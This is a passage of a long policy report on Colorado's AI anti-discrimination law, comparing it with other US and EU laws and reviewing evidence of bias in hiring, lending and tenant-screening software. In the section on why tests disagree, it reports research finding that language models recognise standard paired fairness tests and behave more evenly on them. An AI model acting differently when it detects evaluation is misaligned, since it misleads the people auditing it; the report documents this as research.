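Software contracts often contain indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's losses. These clauses could easily undo the split. In the first row of the table, a contract might require the employer to reimburse the vendor for any discrimination claim. The vendor would pay the accountant $54,000 and recover it from the employer. The employer would then bear the full $90,000, and the vendor would have less reason to fix the gap rule.

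The Act voids such a clause to stop companies from shifting the cost of their own discrimination. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that this applies in both directions, so a large employer can't shift its share to a start-up either. The Act also voids a promise to pay for the other side's legal defense against a claim of such discrimination.

The ban has an exception for misuse. If the employer used a tool for ranking warehouse applicants to choose accountants, the vendor can still enforce a clause that makes the employer cover the vendor's costs. To do so, the vendor must have supplied the file and updates that the Act requires. The exception gives vendors a financial reason to state clearly what their products are not for. Companies can still buy insurance against discrimination claims and agree on other commercial terms.

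However, the ban covers liability for violating Colorado's discrimination laws and doesn't mention federal ones. A vendor could redraft its contract to claim reimbursement only for federal cases, and an employer would need some other ground to refuse to pay.

### The rules and the first months of enforcement

The 2026 Act required the attorney general to write rules by January 1, 2027, about seven and a half months after the governor signed it. The attorney general first had to consult both industry and consumer advocates and hold at least one public hearing.

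| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 13 | Informal comments close, before there is a draft |
| August 11 | Attorney General Phil Weiser's office files the first draft |
| September 4 | Deadline for comments to be considered in the revision |
| October 6 | The office releases the revised draft |
| October 26 | Public hearing; written comments close |
| November 19 | Weiser adopts the final rules, according to Staney |

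Staney is a recruiting specialist, not a legal reporter, but he quotes the adopted text, which makes the date credible. The passage he quotes keeps the presumption of material influence. If the date is right, companies had 43 days, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, between the final rules and the law's start.

Business groups had expected this. Crenshaw, who requested a one-year delay in October, suggested a grace period from enforcement as an alternative. He also asked for a published estimate of compliance costs. According to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, anyone could have requested a formal cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of when the draft appeared in the state register.

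Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified at the October 26 hearing.

The attorney general can't give businesses everything they want, because the legislature set the January 1 date for the duties in the statute. He could postpone only the details that the rules add. Companies would then have to send explanations from January without knowing what the state expected them to contain. That might suit a company that wants to write as little as possible, but it would not help one trying to comply.

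Weiser's office offered leniency instead. Crenshaw quotes a letter accompanying the October draft, in which the office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies adjusted. He objects that the letter defines neither phrase, gives no examples and doesn't bind anyone. If the office can't delay the rules, he wants it to say so officially and write the leniency policy into them.

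He is right that a company can't rely on the letter in court. But the statute already gives most first offenders 60 days to fix the violation, and the companies singled out in the letter are largely those that lose this protection by acting knowingly. For now, the pause agreed in the xAI case protects those companies too.

Weiser, whose office sent the letter, has served the two terms that Colorado allows and leaves on January 12, 2027, eleven days after the law takes effect. His successor, elected in November, will decide which cases to bring and can abandon the letter's policy without changing any rules.

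## How does Colorado's approach compare with other laws?

A law on biased software can require companies to prevent discrimination, punish them after it happens, or require them to tell people about a decision and let them contest it. Colorado chose prevention in 2024 and switched to the third approach in 2026. Most other laws combine these approaches but rely mainly on one.

| Law | Main method | Status in early December 2026 |
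|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2021 insurance law | Prevention | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Prevention | Begin December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit tools |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | Punishment | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Texas's AI law | Punishment, for intentional discrimination only | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California's ADMT rules | Telling and contesting | Duties begin January 1, 2027 |
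| Connecticut's 2026 law | Telling | Covers hiring tools deployed from October 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Telling and contesting | Duties begin January 1, 2027 |

### Prevention in Europe and in Colorado's insurance industry

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the surviving law most similar to Colorado's 2024 Act. The EU law's high-risk uses include analyzing résumés and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Before selling software that ranks résumés in Europe, the maker will have to run a risk-management process, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the software so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. A regulator can fine a company that skips these steps even if the company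 didn't intend to discriminate and nobody has suffered discrimination.

Under EU law, a tool meant for selecting job applicants is high-risk if it profiles them, even when a recruiter makes the final choice. This avoids Colorado's dispute over how much a score must influence a decision. The EU rule is easier to apply than Colorado's "materially influence" test, but it also covers tools whose scores recruiters mostly ignore.

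These rules were due to start in August 2026. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. Colorado's companies similarly complained about preparing for duties that nobody had spelled out, but Colorado responded by dropping most of those duties.

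The delay may matter less than an exemption for older products. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A ranker on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, while an identical one launched the following January would have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

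The amending law also addresses a problem that neither Colorado Act solved, the lack of data for comparing groups. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on traits such as race. The amending law lets makers and users of high-risk tools process this data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they can't share it with anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

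Since 2021, Colorado has had a prevention law that applies only to insurers. It covers their use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories and shopping habits, and of algorithms that rely on such data. An insurer breaks the law, even if it didn't mean to discriminate, when the data or algorithm correlates with a protected characteristic such as race, the result is disproportionately bad for people with that characteristic, and the difference is greater than the underlying insurance risk can reasonably explain. If an insurer's model led it to charge one group 12 percent more on average, but expected claims justified only 4 percent more, the insurer would have to account for the rest.

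The state's insurance regulator added rules on how insurers must govern and document these models, for life insurers in 2023 and for auto and health insurers in 2025. In a 2023 draft on testing, it proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums. The insurance law probably survived because it covers one industry, with a regulator that already examines insurers' prices and can write rules for one product at a time. The 2024 Act applied the same duty of care to landlords, hospitals and software start-ups, and assigned enforcement to an office that doesn't supervise any of them.

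### Punishment with and without proof of intent

Illinois and Texas both punish discrimination by AI, but they disagree about what counts.

In Illinois, an employer breaks the law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, even if the employer didn't intend it. The law also forbids using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics. According to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, the people affected can file a charge with the state or bring a civil complaint in state court, so they don't have to wait for an attorney general to act.

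Employers in Illinois must also notify people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, but the state has not settled the details, including what the notice must say. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026) announced proposed rules in May. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the department postponed them on June 2 to work with other agencies and gave no new date. The proposal would have required notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, a lower threshold than Colorado's. Employers would have had to name the AI product and its vendor, and describe the product's purpose, the data it collects and the jobs involved.

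A second Illinois law, which goes further, takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the Colorado and California duties. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) explains that the Civil Rights Safeguard Act adds disparate impact to the state's civil rights law for employment, credit and public accommodations, whether or not a company uses software. An employer can defend a hiring rule by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose that no less discriminatory method could meet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Bill to Ban Disparate Impact Job Bias Goes to Pritzker* (2026). That looks tougher than federal law, which requires applicants to identify the less discriminatory method. An Illinois employer defending the rule against long employment gaps might have to show that no less discriminatory method, such as a skills test,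 would have served its purpose.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg links the timing of the Illinois bill, and of similar moves in New York and New Jersey, to President Trump's order against disparate-impact enforcement. These states are strengthening the kind of ordinary anti-discrimination law that Colorado's 2026 Act relies on.

Texas, by contrast, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. Private employers don't have to tell job applicants that they use AI.

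The Texas law forbids an employer from adopting the gap rule to keep women out, but older employment law already did. It allows an employer to adopt the rule to save its recruiters time, even if the rule removes four times as many skilled women as men. The law therefore gives a rejected applicant very little new protection. Its supporters can reply that a company knows exactly what it must not do and has no reason to adjust scores by race or sex to avoid a lawsuit. The Justice Department objected that Colorado's 2024 Act gave companies such a reason. But biased software rarely comes with evidence of intent, and a vendor that never tests its ranker can truthfully say it didn't know the software was biased.

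### Telling people: California and Connecticut

California's rules come from its privacy agency and are part of the state's consumer privacy law. They apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, data on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Unlike Colorado's 2026 Act, they don't cover nonprofits.

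The rules' main limit is that they apply only when a tool replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyze the output along with any other relevant information.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier draft was broader. The version preserved in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, which would have included many résumé rankers. StateScoop reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged the agency not to over-regulate AI, and that it removed every reference to artificial intelligence. The agency denied that this created a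 loophole, since the rules cover any technology that performs the same function. It's right, and dropping "substantially facilitate" excludes far more tools than removing the references to AI.

Where the rules do apply, people get more than they would in Colorado. Before using the tool, the business must explain what kinds of data affect the output, how it uses the output and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the tool processed their data and what it produced. The business must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. None of the other US laws in the table includes an opt-out.

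For job applicants, though, the opt-out may be hard to use. An employer doesn't have to offer it for a tool used solely to assess people's ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that relies on this exception should have some evidence that its tool doesn't discriminate, so the exception could encourage testing that the notice rules don't require.

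Colorado's trigger is broader than California's on the text, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says. The difference will be smaller in practice if Colorado's final rules keep Standard 2 from the October draft. An employer could then rebut the presumption of material influence with much the same evidence that shows human involvement in California, provided the recruiter's other information also supported the outcome. California's rules also put no duties on the tool's maker, so an employer there can't use those rules to get a file from its vendor.

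Connecticut requires disclosure about automated decisions, but only in employment. The governor signed the bill on May 27, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers a tool whose output "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision. Before deciding, the employer must give the applicant a written notice with the tool's trade name and purpose, the categories and sources of personal data, and how the tool will assess that data. A Colorado applicant gets much of this information only after a rejection. But these provisions don't give a rejected applicant in Connecticut an explanation, a chance to correct the data, or human review.

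An employer must give the notice if it "deploys" a tool, meaning puts it into use, on or after October 1, 2027. Under a literal reading, an employer that starts using a ranking tool in September 2027 might never have to give anyone notice, much like the European vendor that launches early. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, and may offer 60 days to fix violations that occur before 2028.

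Connecticut's law, unlike Colorado's, lets a court weighing a discrimination complaint consider the employer's anti-bias testing, including how recent and thorough it was, what it found and what the employer did about it. Using an automated tool is no defense to such a complaint. California's separate civil rights rules on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, also make testing relevant. Employers therefore have some reason to test for bias and act on what they find, even though they aren't required to test.

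### One employer under each law

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue hires accountants in all these places and uses software to score each applicant. A trained recruiter reads every résumé alongside its score and can overrule the software. The table covers only the laws it names, as they will apply once their duties begin.

| Law | Before the decision | After a rejection | Who can take action |
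|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act, had it taken effect | Risk program, impact assessment, notice | Reasons, correction, appeal | Attorney general |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Notice, if the score materially influences the decision | Explanation, correction and human review, on the same condition | Attorney general |
| California's ADMT rules | Nothing, because the recruiter's review is human involvement | Nothing | Privacy agency or attorney general |
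| Illinois's AI law | Notice | No explanation, but liability if the tool's use has a discriminatory effect | The applicant or the state |
| Texas's AI law | Nothing | Liability only for intentional discrimination | Attorney general |
| Connecticut's 2026 law | Detailed notice, if the score meaningfully alters the outcome | Nothing | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Trained oversight, monitoring, logs, notice | Explanation on request | National regulators |
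| Colorado's insurance law | Nothing, because hiring is not insurance | Nothing | Insurance commissioner |

If the recruiter starts approving the software's rejections without reading the résumés, the company's duties in Illinois and Europe stay the same. In California, the company goes from having no duties to owing applicants a full notice, access to the results and, unless the hiring exception applies, an opt-out or appeal. In Colorado, it loses its best argument that the score didn't matter. The protection an applicant gets in Los Angeles or Denver therefore depends on how carefully someone read her résumé, which she can't observe.

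European applicants may have some protection before December 2027. EU privacy law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to software's ranking of applicants if the recruiter nearly always follows it.

### Did other states copy the 2024 Act?

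Several other states considered bills similar to Colorado's. Virginia's legislature passed one in February 2025 that included a duty of care and impact assessments. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, arguing that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would burden the AI industry. The first version of Texas's AI bill also included a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems, but its sponsor replaced it with the intent-based bill that became law.

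Connecticut is the most informative comparison because Colorado's sponsor had worked on the original model with a Connecticut senator. Connecticut dropped that model in stages. The version of its bill that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analyzed on April 2 still had separate duties for adverse decisions and banned employers from using automated tools in a way that caused discrimination. By April 22, according to the Assembly's next analysis, the bill had replaced the ban with the rule that using such a tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that the final law requires no risk assessments or internal governance and doesn't address "algorithmic discrimination."

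DLA Piper sees Colorado's repeal as part of a national trend toward narrower AI laws. Texas and Connecticut fit that trend well, but Illinois doesn't. Its AI law covers only employment and requires less paperwork than Colorado's 2024 Act would have, but unlike that Act, it makes employers liable for discriminatory effects and lets applicants sue.

Colorado's vocabulary has spread more widely than its duty of care. Connecticut's law divides responsibility between developers and deployers, requires developers to give deployers the information they need, and uses the phrase "substantial factor", which caused a lot of trouble in Colorado. The Connecticut law's definition of the technology closely matches the one in Colorado's 2026 Act, which Polis had signed two weeks earlier.

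## How strong is the evidence that AI decision tools discriminate?

Lawmakers in all these places assumed that decision software can put some groups at an unfair disadvantage. There is good evidence that some of it does, including software that employers and lenders have used on real people. The evidence that software is generally worse than the people it replaces is much weaker. An older language model favored white and male names, but most newer models don't.

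Researchers mostly look for discrimination in one of two ways. The first is a paired test, which gives a tool two copies of the same application under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compares the results. Anyone with access to a language model can run one cheaply. But a paired test would miss the rule against long employment gaps from the earlier examples, because both copies would have the same gap. Finding a rule like that requires the second method, comparing the results of real applicants, which companies rarely share. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how names affect language models' outputs, but much less about how the products on sale affect different groups.

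### A hiring tool that passed one test and failed another

Some of the most useful data come from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics did not use race to score applicants, and it aimed to remove bias from each scoring model.

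Across all positions together, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. But US guidelines apply that threshold to each job separately, and pooling the positions had hidden large gaps in some of them. In 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data, the software recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the top group's rate, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The software showed a disparity of this kind against Asian applicants in 5.3 percent of positions and against white applicants in 0.5 percent.

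If the software had recommended Black applicants at the top group's rate in the failing positions, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed the screening, about 7 percent of all the applications they submitted.

About 60 percent of applicants didn't state their race, and the data end before language models became common in offices. Bommasani and colleagues also didn't test whether applicants who scored higher did the job better, so their results are warning signs but don't prove unlawful discrimination.

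The study gives some support to the fear that one vendor's software can keep the same person out of many jobs. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected for all ten, more than chance would predict. The researchers found no such clustering in data from an experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US employers. But when they ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the company's models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. The software would therefore have recommended everyone in that sample for some jobs, though some people had applied for jobs where it did not recommend them.

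### Do language models prefer white men?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the model decided whether to offer each a phone interview. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear difference.

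The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.9 points, while most later models favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

An even more recent test, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found no reliable difference by race in any of its 36 planned comparisons. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. But they used only 12 basic applications in each field, and their ranking tests in lending and triage could have missed a modest bias.

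The effects are larger when the application explicitly states the person's group. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. The models that companies had trained to follow instructions and social norms chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical white candidates, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical candidates without disabilities.

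That training seems to be the cause. In ten pairs of models that differed only in whether they had received it, the trained versions favored women and Black candidates about five times as strongly and penalized disability two and a half times as heavily. In the one model family with fully public training data, the safety examples covered disability less than race or sex. This fits the result but doesn't prove that the thinner coverage caused it.

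Other work points to a disadvantage for disabled applicants. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found that models preferred candidates who said they had no disability to equally qualified candidates who disclosed one. Declining to answer also hurt candidates, so withholding the information may not protect an applicant.

The evidence on age is thin. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that nine of ten models leaned toward older workers, but it measured their agreement with general statements about hiring, not their choices between résumés. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates by age at all. Those refusals don't show how the models would treat an ordinary résumé whose graduation date suggests the applicant's age.

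A preference for women or Black applicants would not make a tool lawful, since discrimination law protects men and white people too.

### Why the tests disagree

Tests for gender bias can give opposite results for hiring and pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favored women in hiring but recommended lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five older models. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 percent. An employer that used a model for both decisions could favor women when hiring and then underpay them.

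The results also depend on how a résumé signals gender. In the pay study, male versions contained words such as "decisive" and female versions words such as "empathetic", so the pay gap partly reflected the wording. The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same description. Three of the four models, acting as an ordinary recruiter, still estimated higher pay for the version with a man's name, title and pronouns. Only one did so when told to act as a senior expert.

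An earlier study of charity appeals found that scoring people one at a time and ranking them side by side produced opposite biases. Some researchers suspected the same would be true of other decisions, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal in hiring, lending or triage. In the rankings, being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race did, and possibly more. A recruiter who pastes in résumés alphabetically may therefore give a small advantage to the candidate whose name comes first, whatever that person's race or sex.

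The researchers also found that models recognize the standard test, which presents identical applications under different names. The models ranked four such applications equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. Equal rankings on this test are weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary applicants, so the researchers relied on rankings of stronger and weaker applications mixed together to hide the purpose.

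Adding realistic details can bring bias back. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Keita and colleagues note that these gaps favored Black and female candidates.

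Bad test design can also create a false gap. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black names appeared to do 0.32 points worse on a five-point scale because the Black and white names were on different applications. Comparing names on comparable applications reduced the gap to 0.01.

Even a careful test of a language model may not show how much a hiring product built on it discriminates, because the vendor adds its own instructions, data and cut-offs, which could make the product better or worse than the model. Paired tests also miss discrimination through proxies. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tried to address this with 60,800 résumés that reflect how qualifications and other traits vary in the population. It separated differences due to job-relevant qualifications from those due to proxies, and found patterns of discrimination that overall scores concealed. This kind of evidence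 is closer to what a court would want to know when applying the gap rule.

### Lending, and why fairness measures conflict

Lending has better records than hiring because lenders find out who repays. In 2018 and 2019, US mortgage lenders turned down about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that differences in credit scores, debt and other risk factors explained most of this gap. Risk factors missing from the data probably account for part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. Their 2024 working paper compares this unexplained gap with one of about 8 points in a landmark study of the early 1990s.

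The automated systems in that study could not use race or neighborhood. Lenders often added their own, stricter standards to the software's recommendations, and those standards could affect minority applicants more. But the researchers were looking for disparate treatment. They didn't examine whether every risk factor was necessary or whether past discrimination had lowered people's credit scores.

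*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a company whose software approved and priced loans without human involvement. If the software priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, which suggests that women paid too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent, less than loans to any other racial group, so Black borrowers seem to have paid too little for their risk.

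The company's software didn't use race or sex. Coots and colleagues rebuilt the risk model from the same data and found that it overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex would have corrected both errors and raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points, but federal law forbids it. The study covers one lender, relies on race inferred from names and addresses, and can't show whether the company wrongly refused anyone.

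A lender may be unable to ignore race and sex while also pricing each group's risk correctly, so these two ideas of fairness can conflict. A similar conflict can arise even when the risk scores are accurate for every group. Suppose a lender approves the applicants its software rates as low risk, 10 percent of whom default, and refuses those it rates as high risk, 50 percent of whom would default.

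| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Low risk, approved | 80 | 40 |
| High risk, refused | 20 | 60 |
| High-risk applicants who would default | 10 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| Applicants who would repay | 82 | 66 |
| Of those, refused | 10 (12%) | 30 (45%) |

The lender can fairly say that a high-risk score means the same thing in both groups, even though Group B applicants who would have repaid were almost four times as likely to be refused as Group A applicants who would have repaid. The approval rates of 80 and 40 percent also fail the four-fifths rule.

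In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no score, however well programmed, can satisfy both kinds of fairness unless the groups have equal default rates or the predictions are perfect. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, which is to keep the scores accurate but design them so that the resulting decisions have equal error rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Disparate-impact law weighs unequal approval rates against the lender's justification for them, and it doesn't settle which measure to use either.

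Language models could introduce new discrimination into lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, free models on 8,373 mortgage applications from neighborhoods with many minority residents, and on a copy of each placed in a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level. Three of the models refused the originals more often than the copies. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York.

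The prompt gave the models each neighborhood's minority percentage, which the mortgage systems in the earlier study could not use. None of the four was a lender's actual product, and one showed almost no gap in its decisions. But that model still gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighborhood copy in most comparisons. This matters for a law built on explanations, because two people with the same finances could receive different lists of things to fix. (An earlier experiment, which Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarizes, stated applicants' race outright and also found more refusals for Black applicants.)

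### Tenant screening has more lawsuits than measurements

Tenant-screening companies keep their formulas secret, and there seems to be no public study of a tenant score comparable to the pymetrics study. Most of the evidence is about the data that goes into the scores. Torres Rodriguez's *Data feminism to mitigate algorithmic harm in tenant screening* cites a 2020 study in which Black people made up 19.9 percent of adult renters in the sampled counties but 32.7 percent of eviction filings. On those figures, Black renters faced about twice as many filings per person as other renters.

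A score that counts filings will therefore tend to rate Black applicants lower, even if the company never sees their race. The size of the effect depends on how much weight the formula gives a filing and what else it includes. A landlord could defend the practice if filings predict unpaid rent, though this would be harder to show for cases that the tenant won.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026) mentions hundreds of federal lawsuits over reports that assigned one person's evictions, debts or criminal record to someone with a similar name. Karpinski argues in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (2025) that such errors lead landlords to reject Black and Latino renters disproportionately. That is plausible, but lawsuits can't establish how often it happens, because they cover only reports that people claim were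 wrong.

In 2024, the screening company SafeRent settled a discrimination case by agreeing that for five years it would not show landlords scores for applicants who use housing vouchers (Techyes, 2024). The settlement ended the case without a finding that the scores discriminated. The claims against Workday also remain allegations.

A better scoring tool may not reduce racial disparities in outcomes. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) studied a county that replaced a criticized questionnaire for housing assistance with a new algorithm. The algorithm's scores were similar across racial groups, but the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps in who got help had narrowed.

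### Are the tools better or worse than people?

Paired experiments on human employers have found discrimination for decades. In one of the largest, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. Keita and colleagues report that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. With about a quarter of applications getting a reply, that is roughly 8 percent fewer. Wang and colleagues, who pooled earlier experiments, arrived at a much larger penalty:

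| Compared with otherwise similar applicants | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants, against white | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more |
| Disabled applicants, against non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Women, against men | 4% more | 13% more |

The models look better than employers on race and disability, and worse on sex. But the employers were filling actual jobs and usually had to infer race from a name, while the models chose among invented candidates whose race the researchers had stated. The table is good evidence that models don't simply copy employers' prejudices, but weaker evidence of what would happen if an employer replaced its recruiters with a model.

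*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison from a field experiment. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool both scored about 1,000 recorded interviews with applicants for technology jobs advertised for the study. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of underrepresented minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, which makes it less likely that the tool simply favored these groups regardless of ability.

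But the recorded format cut the share of applicants who continued by about half before any scoring took place, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish. An employer could therefore use a fairer scorer and still lose many women who would have scored well.

AI interviewers that talk with applicants may do better. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that applicants interviewed by an AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the trial received 70,884 applications, and human recruiters still made the decisions. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the business school, that participants in a survey reported sex discrimination half as often with the AI as with human interviewers. The survey measured applicants' perceptions, not whether anyone treated them unequally.

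In Denmark, recruitment software recommended fewer women relative to men than recruiters contacted on their own. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 candidate searches at the country's largest job portal. After adjusting for the number of men and women in the database, they found that the software's top recommendations included 70 women for every 100 men. Recruiters who searched without the recommendations contacted 81 women for every 100 men, and those who looked at the recommendations first contacted 85. The software may have learned from years when recruiters could see names and photos. However, recruiters chose when to use it, and the overall comparison didn't adjust for qualifications, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

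No one yet knows how many people in Colorado lose a job, loan or home because of biased software. The evidence doesn't support treating every automated tool as likely to discriminate. With current language models, the gaps are usually a few points or less when only the name differs. The more serious risks are that a tool works badly for one group in a particular job, relies on a proxy such as an eviction filing, or penalizes people for a disability. An employer that relies on a vendor's overall averages can easily miss all three.

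## Do bias audits, notices and human review work?

No study has yet shown that bias audits, notices or human review reduce discrimination by software. New York City's audit law has produced few public audits. Rights to correct errors and appeal can help the people who use them, but few people do. Reviewers tend to follow a biased tool's advice when they see it before deciding, though people who re-examine a disputed case seem to do better.

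### New York's bias audits

The 2024 Act never took effect, so its impact assessments were never tested in practice. The closest real test of checking AI tools before they are used is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices.

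Every year, an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how well it scores them, and divide each group's rate by the highest rate. For the résumé ranker in the earlier examples, the result for women would be 0.67. The employer must post a summary on its website but doesn't have to fix anything, so it can post a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the ranker unless ordinary discrimination law forbids it.

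Colorado's 2024 Act didn't require such a calculation or make companies publish their assessments, so New York's experience is better evidence about audits than about the Act as a whole.

*Null Compliance* (2024) found that few employers had posted bias audits or notices. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The law was only a few months old, the sample leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

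The low numbers look like mass disobedience, but they don't prove it, because the law covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on something else

New York's law wouldn't apply to the employer in the earlier example, which gives an interview 60 points, references 25 and the software 15. It still wouldn't apply if the interview counted for 51 points and the software for 49. So two employers can use identical software on the same applicant, and only one of them may need an audit.

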